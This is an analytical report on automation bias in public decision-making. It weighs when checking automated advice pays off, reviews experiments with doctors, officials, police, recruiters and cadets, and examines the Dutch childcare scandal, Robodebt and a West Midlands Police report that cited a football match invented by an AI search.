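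Finally, some advice is hard to check. In a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera argued that the harder it is to verify a system's output, the more likely people are to trust it when they shouldn't. The students only had to glance at a gauge. A caseworker might have to phone a landlord. A minister's analysts might need weeks to rebuild a poverty estimate with a second model, which could contain the same mistakes as the first, and the minister has no source that is always right to check against. If Lyell and Coiera's argument applies to policy simulations, ministers are more likely than pilots to trust automated advice when they shouldn't.

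Caseworkers find it particularly hard to catch a problem the system failed to flag, because they have no warning to show them where to look. In an experiment with AI that searches images for targets, people had more trouble noticing targets the AI had missed than rejecting its false alarms.

### When a check is worth making

Skipping a check is sometimes sensible. A check is worth making if

error rate × loss from an error × chance of catching it > cost of the check

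Suppose a fraud model gets 1% of its recommendations wrong. Each mistake that slips through takes the agency 100 hours of appeals and corrections, and a one-hour check catches 80% of mistakes. Checking a case takes an hour but saves only 0.01 × 100 × 0.8, or 0.8 hours, on average, so a caseworker who skips the check saves her agency an average of 12 minutes per case.

The claimant would calculate differently. If a wrong decision costs him the equivalent of 1,000 hours' pay, the expected gain from the same check is 8 hours' pay. Over 10,000 cases, the two calculations lead to very different policies.

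| | No checks | A check on every case |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that slip through | 100 | 20 |
| Hours spent on checks | 0 | 10,000 |
| Hours the agency spends on appeals and corrections | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| **Agency's total hours** | **10,000** | **12,000** |
| **Claimants' losses, in hours' pay** | **100,000** | **20,000** |

The agency saves 2,000 hours by not checking, but claimants lose an extra 80,000 hours. A hundred errors get through even though no caseworker has been careless or fooled. Whether this is automation bias depends on whose losses count, because 99% accuracy may justify accepting advice unchecked when a mistake means 100 lost hours but not when it means 1,000.

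The calculation also assumes that every case is equally likely to be wrong. If past random checks show that 60 of the 100 errors are among 1,000 claims with unusual paperwork, the error rate in that group is 6%, and a check there gains 4.8 hours even if the agency counts only its own time. A caseworker who accepts everything because the average check isn't worth making would miss these errors, even though checking for them is worthwhile.

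Errors in a policy simulation can do so much harm that even a weak check is worthwhile. Suppose a reform would wrongly cost 100,000 families ten hours' pay each, or a million hours' pay in total. If the model behind it has a 1% chance of containing an error that serious, and a second team has only a 10% chance of finding it, the expected gain from checking is 1,000 hours' pay, or about six months of one analyst's time. A minister therefore can't justify skipping the check by the cost of the analyst. She might reasonably doubt that the second team would find anything, since its chance of success is the hardest of these numbers to estimate.

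### Why better systems can be harder to check

As a system improves, the benefit of checking it falls. In the agency's calculation, a check saves 8 hours at a 10% error rate but only 0.8 hours at 1%. Experience also discourages checking, because a caseworker who has found no mistakes for a month has less reason to keep looking than one who finds a mistake in every tenth file. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to recognise, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

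This does not mean that a better system lets more errors through. What matters is whether vigilance falls faster than the error rate.

| In 10,000 cases | Errors the system makes | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor system | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| Fair system | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| Good system | 100 | 20% | 80 |

Replacing the poor system with the good one helps a lot, even though the reviewer catches a much smaller share of the errors. But replacing the fair system with the good one doubles the number of errors the reviewer misses. An agency that measures only the model's accuracy would record an improvement in both cases.

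Several experiments suggest that people do become less vigilant with automated systems. Parasuraman's work in the early 1990s showed that people monitored a system less well when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. In a study that Romeo and Conti describe, people who first saw what a system did well relied on it more and made more errors than those who first saw its weaknesses. In the cockpit experiment, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, according to Skitka's table of correlations. Her discussion of the table, however, draws the opposite conclusion.

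People may also defer to unreliable systems. The automated diagnosis in the heart-trace experiment was wrong half the time, and doctors still made errors by following it.

The experiments also don't test the low error rates at which the problem ought to be worst. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the mammogram suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases. At a 1% error rate, each participant would have to review about 1,000 cases to meet ten mistakes, which few radiologists would agree to do. People may plausibly catch an even smaller share of such rare mistakes, but nobody has shown that the share falls enough to cancel out the benefit of a better model.

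### Advice from language models

A language model gives a caseworker a recommendation with reasons, in confident prose, and she can ask it questions, whereas a fraud score gives her only a number. The most direct test of whether people catch a language model's mistakes is a randomised trial with physicians. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) published the plan for it in *Trust or Verify*. The physicians diagnosed cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o. According to the abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all of them had training in AI, and the trial compared erroneous recommendations with error-free ones.

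The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with erroneous advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The second group's accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. AI-Rx wrongly attributes the 14-point difference to "AI exposure". Both groups had the AI, so the trial measured the effect of mistakes in the advice, not the effect of having advice. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but the trial still matters because it tested how trained people respond to mistakes.

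Doctors can also underuse a language model's advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials by other researchers. In the first, published in 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well alone. A 2025 trial found that doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. In all three trials, adding a doctor did not reliably improve on the AI alone. Doctors were probably rejecting some correct advice, since they should have outperformed the AI if they had accepted its good advice and corrected the bad. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, as its title indicates, in which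 doctors rely on advice that is wrong.

Explanations often make automated advice more convincing without helping people tell whether it is right. *AI Consilium* cites one study in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. In another, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not prevent this. Romeo and Conti describe a similar result with heatmaps, which colour the part of a scan that influenced the AI. The heatmaps helped radiologists when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they encouraged radiologists to diagnose disease that wasn't there.

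An explanation can increase a doctor's correct decisions by making her more likely to accept advice, even if it doesn't help her tell right advice from wrong. Suppose she accepts 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, and a fluent explanation raises both figures by ten percentage points. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right, her correct decisions rise from 77 to 85, though she accepts six wrong recommendations instead of five. If only 40 are right, her correct decisions fall from 62 to 60. An agency that tested the explanations on easy cases would conclude that they worked, and might then use them on hard cases where they do harm.

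*Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, because confident wording can make an answer seem more certain than it is, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. The same is true of a model's skill in argument. If a caseworker objects that a claimant's papers are in order, a chatbot can give her another reason to refuse him, which a bare fraud score can't do. But she could also ask the chatbot for the strongest evidence in the claimant's favour. An experimenter could separate the effects of fluency and argument by giving people the same recommendations as a bare score, with a written explanation, or in a conversation, and counting how many right and wrong ones they accept in each case.

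The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but that its size and duration appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The physicians' 14 points are therefore a poor estimate of the bias in a benefits office, where caseworkers use different evidence and answer to different managers.

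## What experiments with officials, judges and officers found

Since 2020, researchers have tested how Dutch civil servants and police officers, European recruiters and bankers, and American military cadets respond to automated advice. They have mostly found less deference than Skitka found among students in simulated cockpits. All of these studies concern advice about individual cases, such as a teacher, a suspect's escape route, a job applicant or an aircraft.

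### A teacher's contract

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked 605 Dutch citizens to imagine that they sat on a school board, as ordinary citizens in the Netherlands can. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the school could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half the participants read that the scores came from a machine-learning algorithm, and the other half read that they came from consultants. Both groups were told that the scores were 95% accurate.

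The researchers made the score and the written evaluation conflict. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a positive or mixed evaluation, while the negative evaluation went to a teacher who had scored 6 or 8. A participant who dismissed the teacher with the 4 was therefore following the score over the written evaluation. They repeated the experiment with 904 more citizens and then with 1,345 civil servants.

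| | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens could be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. They took part just after a scandal over a discriminatory childcare-benefits algorithm had brought down the Dutch government, and a third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap shrank to 6.9% against 8.8% and was no longer significant. This fits the researchers' view that the scandal had made officials wary of algorithms, although a group of 498 is too small to detect a modest gap reliably.

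In the civil servants' version of the experiment, the teacher with the lowest score always had the best written evaluation, which made the score easier to reject. The table therefore does not show that civil servants defer less than citizens do.

A comparison between an algorithm and an expert also can't rule out automation bias. If 60% of participants had followed a bad score from each source, there would have been no difference between the two, even though over-reliance was severe. The comparison helps an agency that wants to replace its consultants with software. But an agency deciding whether to show its staff a score at all needs to know what they would do without one, and the Dutch studies had no group that worked without a score.

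About nine in ten people rejected the score, so few can have relied on it too much. In the first study's algorithm group, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, and almost as many (11.2%) dismissed the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation.

The teachers were fictional, so there is no answer to whether participants were right to reject the score. If the score really was 95% accurate, most participants may have shown algorithm aversion. They may also have doubted the 95% figure, which would be healthy because they were given no evidence for it.

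### Advice that fits what people already think

In the second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence. For about half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Dutch surname. For the rest, her surname was El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% dismissed her when she had a Dutch name and 12.3% when she had a Moroccan one.

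This result is weaker than it looks. It is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, compared with 0.083 on the usual two-sided test). The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers registered their prediction in advance. The larger problem is that most of the effect came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score.

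| Source of the score | Dismissed the teacher with a Dutch name | Dismissed the teacher with a Moroccan name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% | 1.0 points |
| Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% | 6.7 points |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected the opposite, because an algorithm's apparent objectivity might make people feel free to act on a prejudice. The gap between the two rows is not statistically significant, so the study does not show that algorithms reduce the bias either. The study provides some evidence that people follow advice selectively, but very little that they do so with an algorithm's advice in particular.

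The civil servants showed the opposite pattern, dismissing 5.0% of the teachers with a Moroccan name and 8.3% of those with a Dutch one. The researchers think the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. They also acknowledge that officials on a panel linked to the government may have given the answer they thought would look good. The teachers were fictional, so treating them fairly had no real consequences for the officials.

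Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, tested a different kind of prior belief, the professional judgement of 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios about a fleeing suspect, in which an AI system recommended one of two places to wait. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the suspect to flee by motorway in a fast car. The AI's recommendation agreed with that expectation in some versions and contradicted it in others.

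Officers rated their trust in the recommendations on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.3 for recommendations that matched their judgement. For those that contradicted it, the average was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, but the effect of explanations was not statistically significant. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, but it is partly good reasoning. Suppose an officer would choose the right location 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right about 63% of the time. The officer should trust the AI less when it contradicts her, but she should still follow it.

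The study cannot show how many officers made that mistake, because neither location was the right one. Another group of officers received no recommendation, but the researchers dropped it from the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses. That group could have shown how often the advice changed an officer's choice. An officer who would have gone to the motorway anyway counts as following an AI that sends her there, even though it didn't influence her.

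### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment that does measure influence, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, not officials. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay.

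The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had done, or how much that applicant had repaid. One group chose without help. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from an AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

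The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, so the warning made no apparent difference. They didn't follow either one much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

The AI's advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without an AI, they somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the discriminatory AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

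The Commission's two summaries of the experiment emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) warned that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. Both can be true. Suppose recruiters make 1,000 choices between a man and an equally good woman, and without advice they choose the man 480 times. If a discriminatory AI switches 50 of their choices from the woman to the man, they choose the man 530 times. The recruiters have ignored the AI in 95% of cases, but women have gone from getting 40 more jobs than men to getting 60 fewer. A manager who watched one recruiter for a day would probably not notice the AI's influence.

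Gaudeul and colleagues call the low compliance algorithm aversion, because most professionals would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Those with an AI earned no more than those without. But pay depended on sums and repayments, not fairness, so a recruiter who lost money by refusing to mark women down was not necessarily making a mistake. The AI may also have looked better than it would in practice, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test it on.

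The experiment found no sign that an AI gives people licence to discriminate. The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices by the same amount with or without advice. They followed the discriminatory AI more often when they shared its bias, but that would happen even if the advice influenced everyone equally, because a recruiter who already prefers men will agree more often with an AI that favours men.

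### Cadets and aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. It included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university, to match the cadets.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

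The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide. In rounds with an AI, the public switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 9.0% of trials (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9% (20 of 516). These totals appear to include trials in which the AI was right, where this error was impossible. The researchers' statistical model, which uses only trials with wrong advice, estimates rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

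The paper gives two sets of rates for how often people changed their answer after any advice, right or wrong. Its tables give 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets, but its text gives 11.6% and 6.5% without explaining the difference. The table figures are easier to interpret because the tables include the number of trials. In both sets, the public switched much more often than the cadets.

The cadets also seemed to pay more attention than the public to the quality of the advice. They switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public switched almost equally often for both. Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst.

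Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience of AI made the cadets better judges of advice, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets may instead have been better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% right when practising, against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. It makes sense for people who are guessing to take advice from a system that might do better, but cadets who could do the task had more reason to keep their own answers.

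To allow for this, the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI, and the cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice. But five practice answers are a crude measure of skill, and the practice rounds had no time limit or hidden features, so some of the difference in skill probably remained.

The timing of the surveys also complicates the comparison, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so the cadets had had far more chances to see an AI make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed, which is true, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much either, which they did not test. Surveying civilian students in 2025 as well would have helped to separate the effect of West Point from that of greater exposure to chatbots.

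The paper also reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials. This seems to count everyone who kept their answer when the AI was right, including people who already agreed with it and so had no advice to reject. If the AI was right in half the trials, as the design implies, each group switched to the right answer in roughly one in ten of those trials. The cadets presumably had fewer wrong answers to correct, so when they were wrong, they may have been more willing than members of the public to accept the AI's correction. The matching 45% figures would not show this difference.

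### When an override helps

Rejecting good advice can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, followed their own mistaken judgement instead.

Frequent overrides can also add more mistakes than they correct. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice that is right 90% of the time. An official who overrides ten recommendations at random will, on average, correct one mistake and make nine new ones. To correct at least as many mistakes as she makes, she has to pick recommendations that are wrong at least half the time, five times the system's average error rate. If the system is 99% accurate, they have to be 50 times as likely to be wrong as the average recommendation. She can find them if she has information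 the system lacks, such as what a claimant's landlord said on the phone, but not if she only has a general feeling that the system is unreliable.

This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally bad. If *p* is the chance that a fraud flag is wrong, a caseworker should override the flag when

*p* × harm of refusing an honest claimant > (1 − *p*) × harm of paying a dishonest one

If refusing an honest claimant does nine times as much harm as paying a dishonest one, an official should override any flag that has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Most of the flags she overrides might be correct, so an auditor who counted her mistakes without weighing the harm would conclude that she should have accepted the system's flags.

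### Judges and child-welfare screeners

American courts give judges risk scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime if released before trial. Kentucky made the scores mandatory in 2011. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, who found that judges released more people at first but had almost returned to their old habits within a few years. Judges were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a Black one. This is evidence of selective adherence in real decisions, though a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effects of other changes in the same period.

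Green and Chen found a similar pattern in experiments with members of the public, who relied on the score more when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. In another experiment that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite, participants did not significantly change their decisions in response to a score even after learning how accurate it was.

In *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, Imai and colleagues reported a trial that randomly provided or withheld a risk score in cases at a Wisconsin court. The scores had little overall effect on the decisions. Judges who are hard to influence are unlikely to have much automation bias, but they also gain little from a good score.

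The strongest field evidence that overrides do harm comes from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of American bail decisions. Most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, although a minority did better. An agency that banned overrides would prevent many mistakes, but it would also lose the good judgement of that minority.

Studies like this have to solve a difficult problem, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants. A strict judge releases 80, of whom eight commit a crime before trial, and overrides the algorithm to detain the other 20. If two of those 20 would have committed a crime, she has done no better than detaining 20 people at random. If eight would have, she has identified a group four times as likely to commit a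 crime as the people she released.

One solution is to compare judges. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, a strict judge and a lenient one will see similar defendants. Suppose the strict judge detains 20 of 100 defendants, and eight of the 80 he releases commit crimes. If the lenient judge releases all 100 of his defendants and ten commit crimes, the strict judge's detentions probably prevented about two crimes. If 16 commit crimes, the figure is about eight. Few judges release everyone, however, so researchers have to extrapolate from the most lenient ones, and the answer depends partly on how they do it.

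With this method, researchers also score every decision by the outcome they chose to measure. A judge may detain a man because he has threatened to kill his wife, even though his overall risk of reoffending is low. A measure that counts all crimes equally would probably record the detention as a bad override.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a more encouraging case in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Screeners at an American child-abuse hotline used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The researchers later compared the displayed scores with those the system should have shown, and found that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong ones, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

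Unlike the participants in most experiments, these screeners did not know that anyone was testing them, and they had other information about the families. A score counted as "wrong" here if it differed from what the system should have calculated, but a correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a child. The screeners' success in handling a software fault does not show that they could catch errors built into the model, particularly if those errors came from records that also shaped their own judgement.

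### From single cases to policy simulations

No published experiment appears to have given some policymakers an incorrect simulation result and measured whether they followed it. The university evacuation project that Li and colleagues described is probably the closest, but it had no comparison group and no deliberately introduced error.

The low rates of deference in the Dutch and American experiments may not carry over to policy simulations. Participants on the imaginary school board could easily reject the score because the same table included a written evaluation, and the cadets had a picture guide to consult. A minister who reads that a reform will put 250,000 people in poverty seldom has a second estimate to compare with that figure.

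Selective adherence seems more likely to carry over to policy simulation, because ministers usually have stronger views about their own reforms than police officers have about escape routes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite earlier experiments, some with politicians, in which decision-makers gave more weight to performance figures that matched their beliefs and disputed those that didn't. The figures described public services rather than the projected effects of a policy, but they are more like a simulation result than a risk score is.

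Slow feedback makes it hard to predict how deference to policy simulations would develop. Both Dutch research teams suspect that officials will defer more as they gain experience of reliable systems. A caseworker might see a thousand scores in a year and learn how some of those cases turned out. A minister might see five major simulations before she changes jobs, and the policies may not have taken effect by then. She would have to base her trust on something else, such as the analysts' reputation.

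The participants in these experiments also decided alone, while a large reform passes through several teams of officials. One sceptic could catch an error that the others missed, or each team could assume that another had checked. Working in pairs did not help Skitka's students, but both students in a pair had the same goal. A finance ministry, by contrast, has a motive to look for mistakes in another department's estimate, at least when the estimate makes a reform look cheap.

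Policy decisions also have no single right answer. Two ministers can believe the same poverty estimate and vote differently because one cares more about the savings. An experiment would therefore have to measure what officials believe as well as what they decide. Researchers could ask teams of officials how many people a fictional reform would make poor, show them a simulation result, and ask again. Some teams would get a correct result, and others would get one with an error they could find in the briefing papers, such as a table that counts households as people. If a team raised its estimate from 100,000 to 250,000 because of the faulty table, it would have relied too much on the simulation, however its members then voted.

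## How deadlines, targets and blame encourage deference

Unlike the people in these experiments, real officials usually have a backlog to clear and a manager to please, and that pressure can make them follow a system they distrust. An agency can't fix that by teaching its staff to be more sceptical.

### Sceptical staff who follow the system anyway

Suppose a caseworker has to clear 40 fraud flags in a 450-minute working day. Accepting a flag takes five minutes, and properly checking the claimant's documents takes another 20. Accepting all 40 would take 200 minutes, which leaves time for 12 checks. If four of the flags are wrong and she can't tell in advance which, she will find about one of them. The other three honest claimants will lose their money even if she doubts the system.

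Now suppose her agency requires a written explanation, which takes 20 minutes, for every override but none for accepting a flag. She overrides only about one flag a day, so the rule takes little time overall. But the extra work comes just when she has found a doubtful case, and she could spend those 20 minutes checking another claim. If the evidence is mixed, she will be tempted to accept the flag. The rule sensibly discourages careless overrides, which do harm, but it does nothing to stop her from accepting flags without checking them properly.

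Blame can distort her decisions even when she has plenty of time. When refusing an honest claimant does far more harm than paying a dishonest one, she should override even some flags that are probably right. But her managers may see it differently. A dishonest claimant whom she paid despite a warning is an embarrassment, while an honest one whom she refused may never complain. If *p* is the chance that the flag is wrong, she minimises the blame she can expect by overriding only when

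*p* × blame for refusing an honest claimant > (1 − *p*) × blame for paying a dishonest one

If an official would get nine times as much blame for a wrong payment as for a wrong refusal, she minimises her expected blame by overriding a flag only when she thinks it is more than 90% likely to be wrong. She will therefore accept a flag that she thinks is 80% likely to be wrong. This is still automation bias, but she defers to avoid blame, not because she believes the flag.

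An agency can also lose the people who know when to disagree with the model. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists coped much better with wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones. An agency that pays for a new system by cutting its most experienced caseworkers may therefore make more errors of commission than expected from the system's accuracy. If the supplier keeps the model's workings secret, the remaining staff also have to justify their overrides without knowing how the model reached its output.

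HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* summarises the British police inspectorate's recent findings on retrospective facial recognition, which compares a face from CCTV, for example, with the police's custody photographs. Investigators did not always get the training and support they needed to understand the technology's limits. Some of the less experienced ones did not always understand that they had to corroborate a possible match through further enquiries. An officer who doesn't know that a check is required is unlikely to ask for time to make it.

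Evidence about reviewers' time is harder to find. Thorne, in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, notes that checking every significant claim a chatbot makes uses up some of the time the chatbot saved. A manager who shortens a report's deadline because AI will help write it leaves no time for those checks.

### What would have happened without the output

A bad decision can follow a wrong output without being caused by it. An investigator should first ask whether the official would have made the same decision without the output. If so, she did not defer to it. Otherwise, she may have over-trusted it, but there are other possible explanations.

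| Explanation | Would the decision change without the output? | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Yes | She believed the output and had no other strong reason for the decision |
| Pressure | Yes | She doubted the output but had too little time, or too much to lose, to reject it |
| A bad rule applied on purpose | Often, because the rule generates the output | Managers knew about the flaw and kept the rule |
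| Political cover | No | She had made up her mind before she saw the output |

The same scandal can have more than one explanation. A minister might impose a bad rule on purpose, and a caseworker unaware of its flaws might then trust its results.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it as a self-learning model that was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality. The scores were advice on individual cases, and BTW Media points out that selecting an application was separate from making the final decision about it.

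Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, so they had a chance to catch the model's mistakes. According to a commentary in the AI Incident Database, officials hastily marked claims by parents with dual nationality as fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats the model as a black box, so officials may have been unable to tell why an application had scored highly. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros.

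The tax office could have found the problem before it used the model, but it did not assess the risks to human rights, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the administrative courts, where parents could appeal, knew about the policy's devastating results and ignored them (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024). It also found that the executive was too oblivious to how its decisions affected people, and that the legislature had limited people's access to justice.

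The hasty reviews look like automation bias, but they can't explain the whole scandal. The tax office read the law so strictly that a family could lose its entire benefit over a minor mistake, and a perfectly accurate model would not have softened that penalty. People also chose to use nationality. The data protection authority found that nationality was used unlawfully in several processes, and the risk model was only one of them. Officials who shared the prejudice behind those processes might have rejected the same parents without seeing a score.

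To find out how many parents lost money because an official trusted a score, rather than because of the official's own judgement, researchers would have to compare these decisions with those of officials who reviewed the same files without the scores. A lower rate of fraud among randomly chosen files would not be enough, because the model might simply have selected riskier applications.

The Dutch government resigned in 2021, but the data protection authority said in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has ..." and warned that agencies still widely used ill-considered algorithms that discriminate (DutchNews.nl, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

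### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler system. According to the Royal Commission into the scheme, the government introduced it in 2015 as a budget measure to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to 2010–11. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's income evenly over a longer period.

Suppose a cleaner earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly reporting that she has no income. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year. An averaging system divides that by 26 fortnights and treats her as if she had earned A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefit. It would calculate A$6,500 of undeclared income and demand money back. To disprove the debt, she might need payslips from five years earlier.

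The program could do this calculation without error and pass verification, but nobody could have validated the method as a way to work out what people owed. The Royal Commission found that the method neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law on calculating income.

Officials noticed the legal problem before the scheme started. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that in January and February 2015 the Department of Social Services repeatedly told the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, that the law would need to change. On 20 February the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this possible need, and he agreed that officials should develop a proposal. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use income averaging to decide people's entitlements, and the Royal Commission found the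 proposal misleading.

The later warnings came from outside the two departments. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that oversight agencies held several inquiries and that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019. A tribunal ruling could cancel one person's debt while the department kept using the same method for everyone else. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the commission also made damning comments about the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

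In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised.

There is little evidence that over-trust caused Robodebt, though it often appears in discussions of automation bias. The scheme removed most of the people who might have over-trusted the calculation. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's view that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of a system of business rules that could take only specific, defined actions. The system could not respond to a cleaner's explanation that she had worked for only half the year.

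Many of the debts would not have existed without the averages, so the decisions did depend on the output. But the departments had chosen to use averages, and they had a warning about the law before the first debt notice. Keeping an unlawful rule after such a warning is different from over-trusting the output. Cabinet ministers didn't over-trust income averaging either, if the proposal in front of them didn't mention it. Over-trust better explains why people paid debts they did not owe because they assumed a government department had done its sums properly.

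The officials who left averaging out of the proposal may have done so because they expected it to raise objections. That would be the opposite of trusting it too much. Careless drafting is also possible, but the two departments had been discussing the legal question for weeks.

### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, made up of the council, the police and other bodies, decided that no visiting fans should attend a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. West Midlands Police had recommended this, mainly because of disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024.

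The police used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web, for some of their research. Its best-known error was a reference to a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Cooke's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) reports that someone at the force told his inspectors the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, adds that some of the claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, and that nobody had authorised the use of Copilot.

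The order of events shows how much these errors could have affected the decision.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Quality of the police evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | The police brief the group about Amsterdam | Mostly accurate |
| 9 October | The chair asks for a clearer reason for the police's preference for no away fans | |
| 10 October | The senior officer in charge replies by letter | Several inaccurate claims, some of the material from an AI search |
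| 16 October | The police brief the group again, and it decides on the ban | The letter's errors not repeated |
| 24 October | The police give the group a written report for a fresh decision, and the ban stays | At least eight errors, including the invented match |

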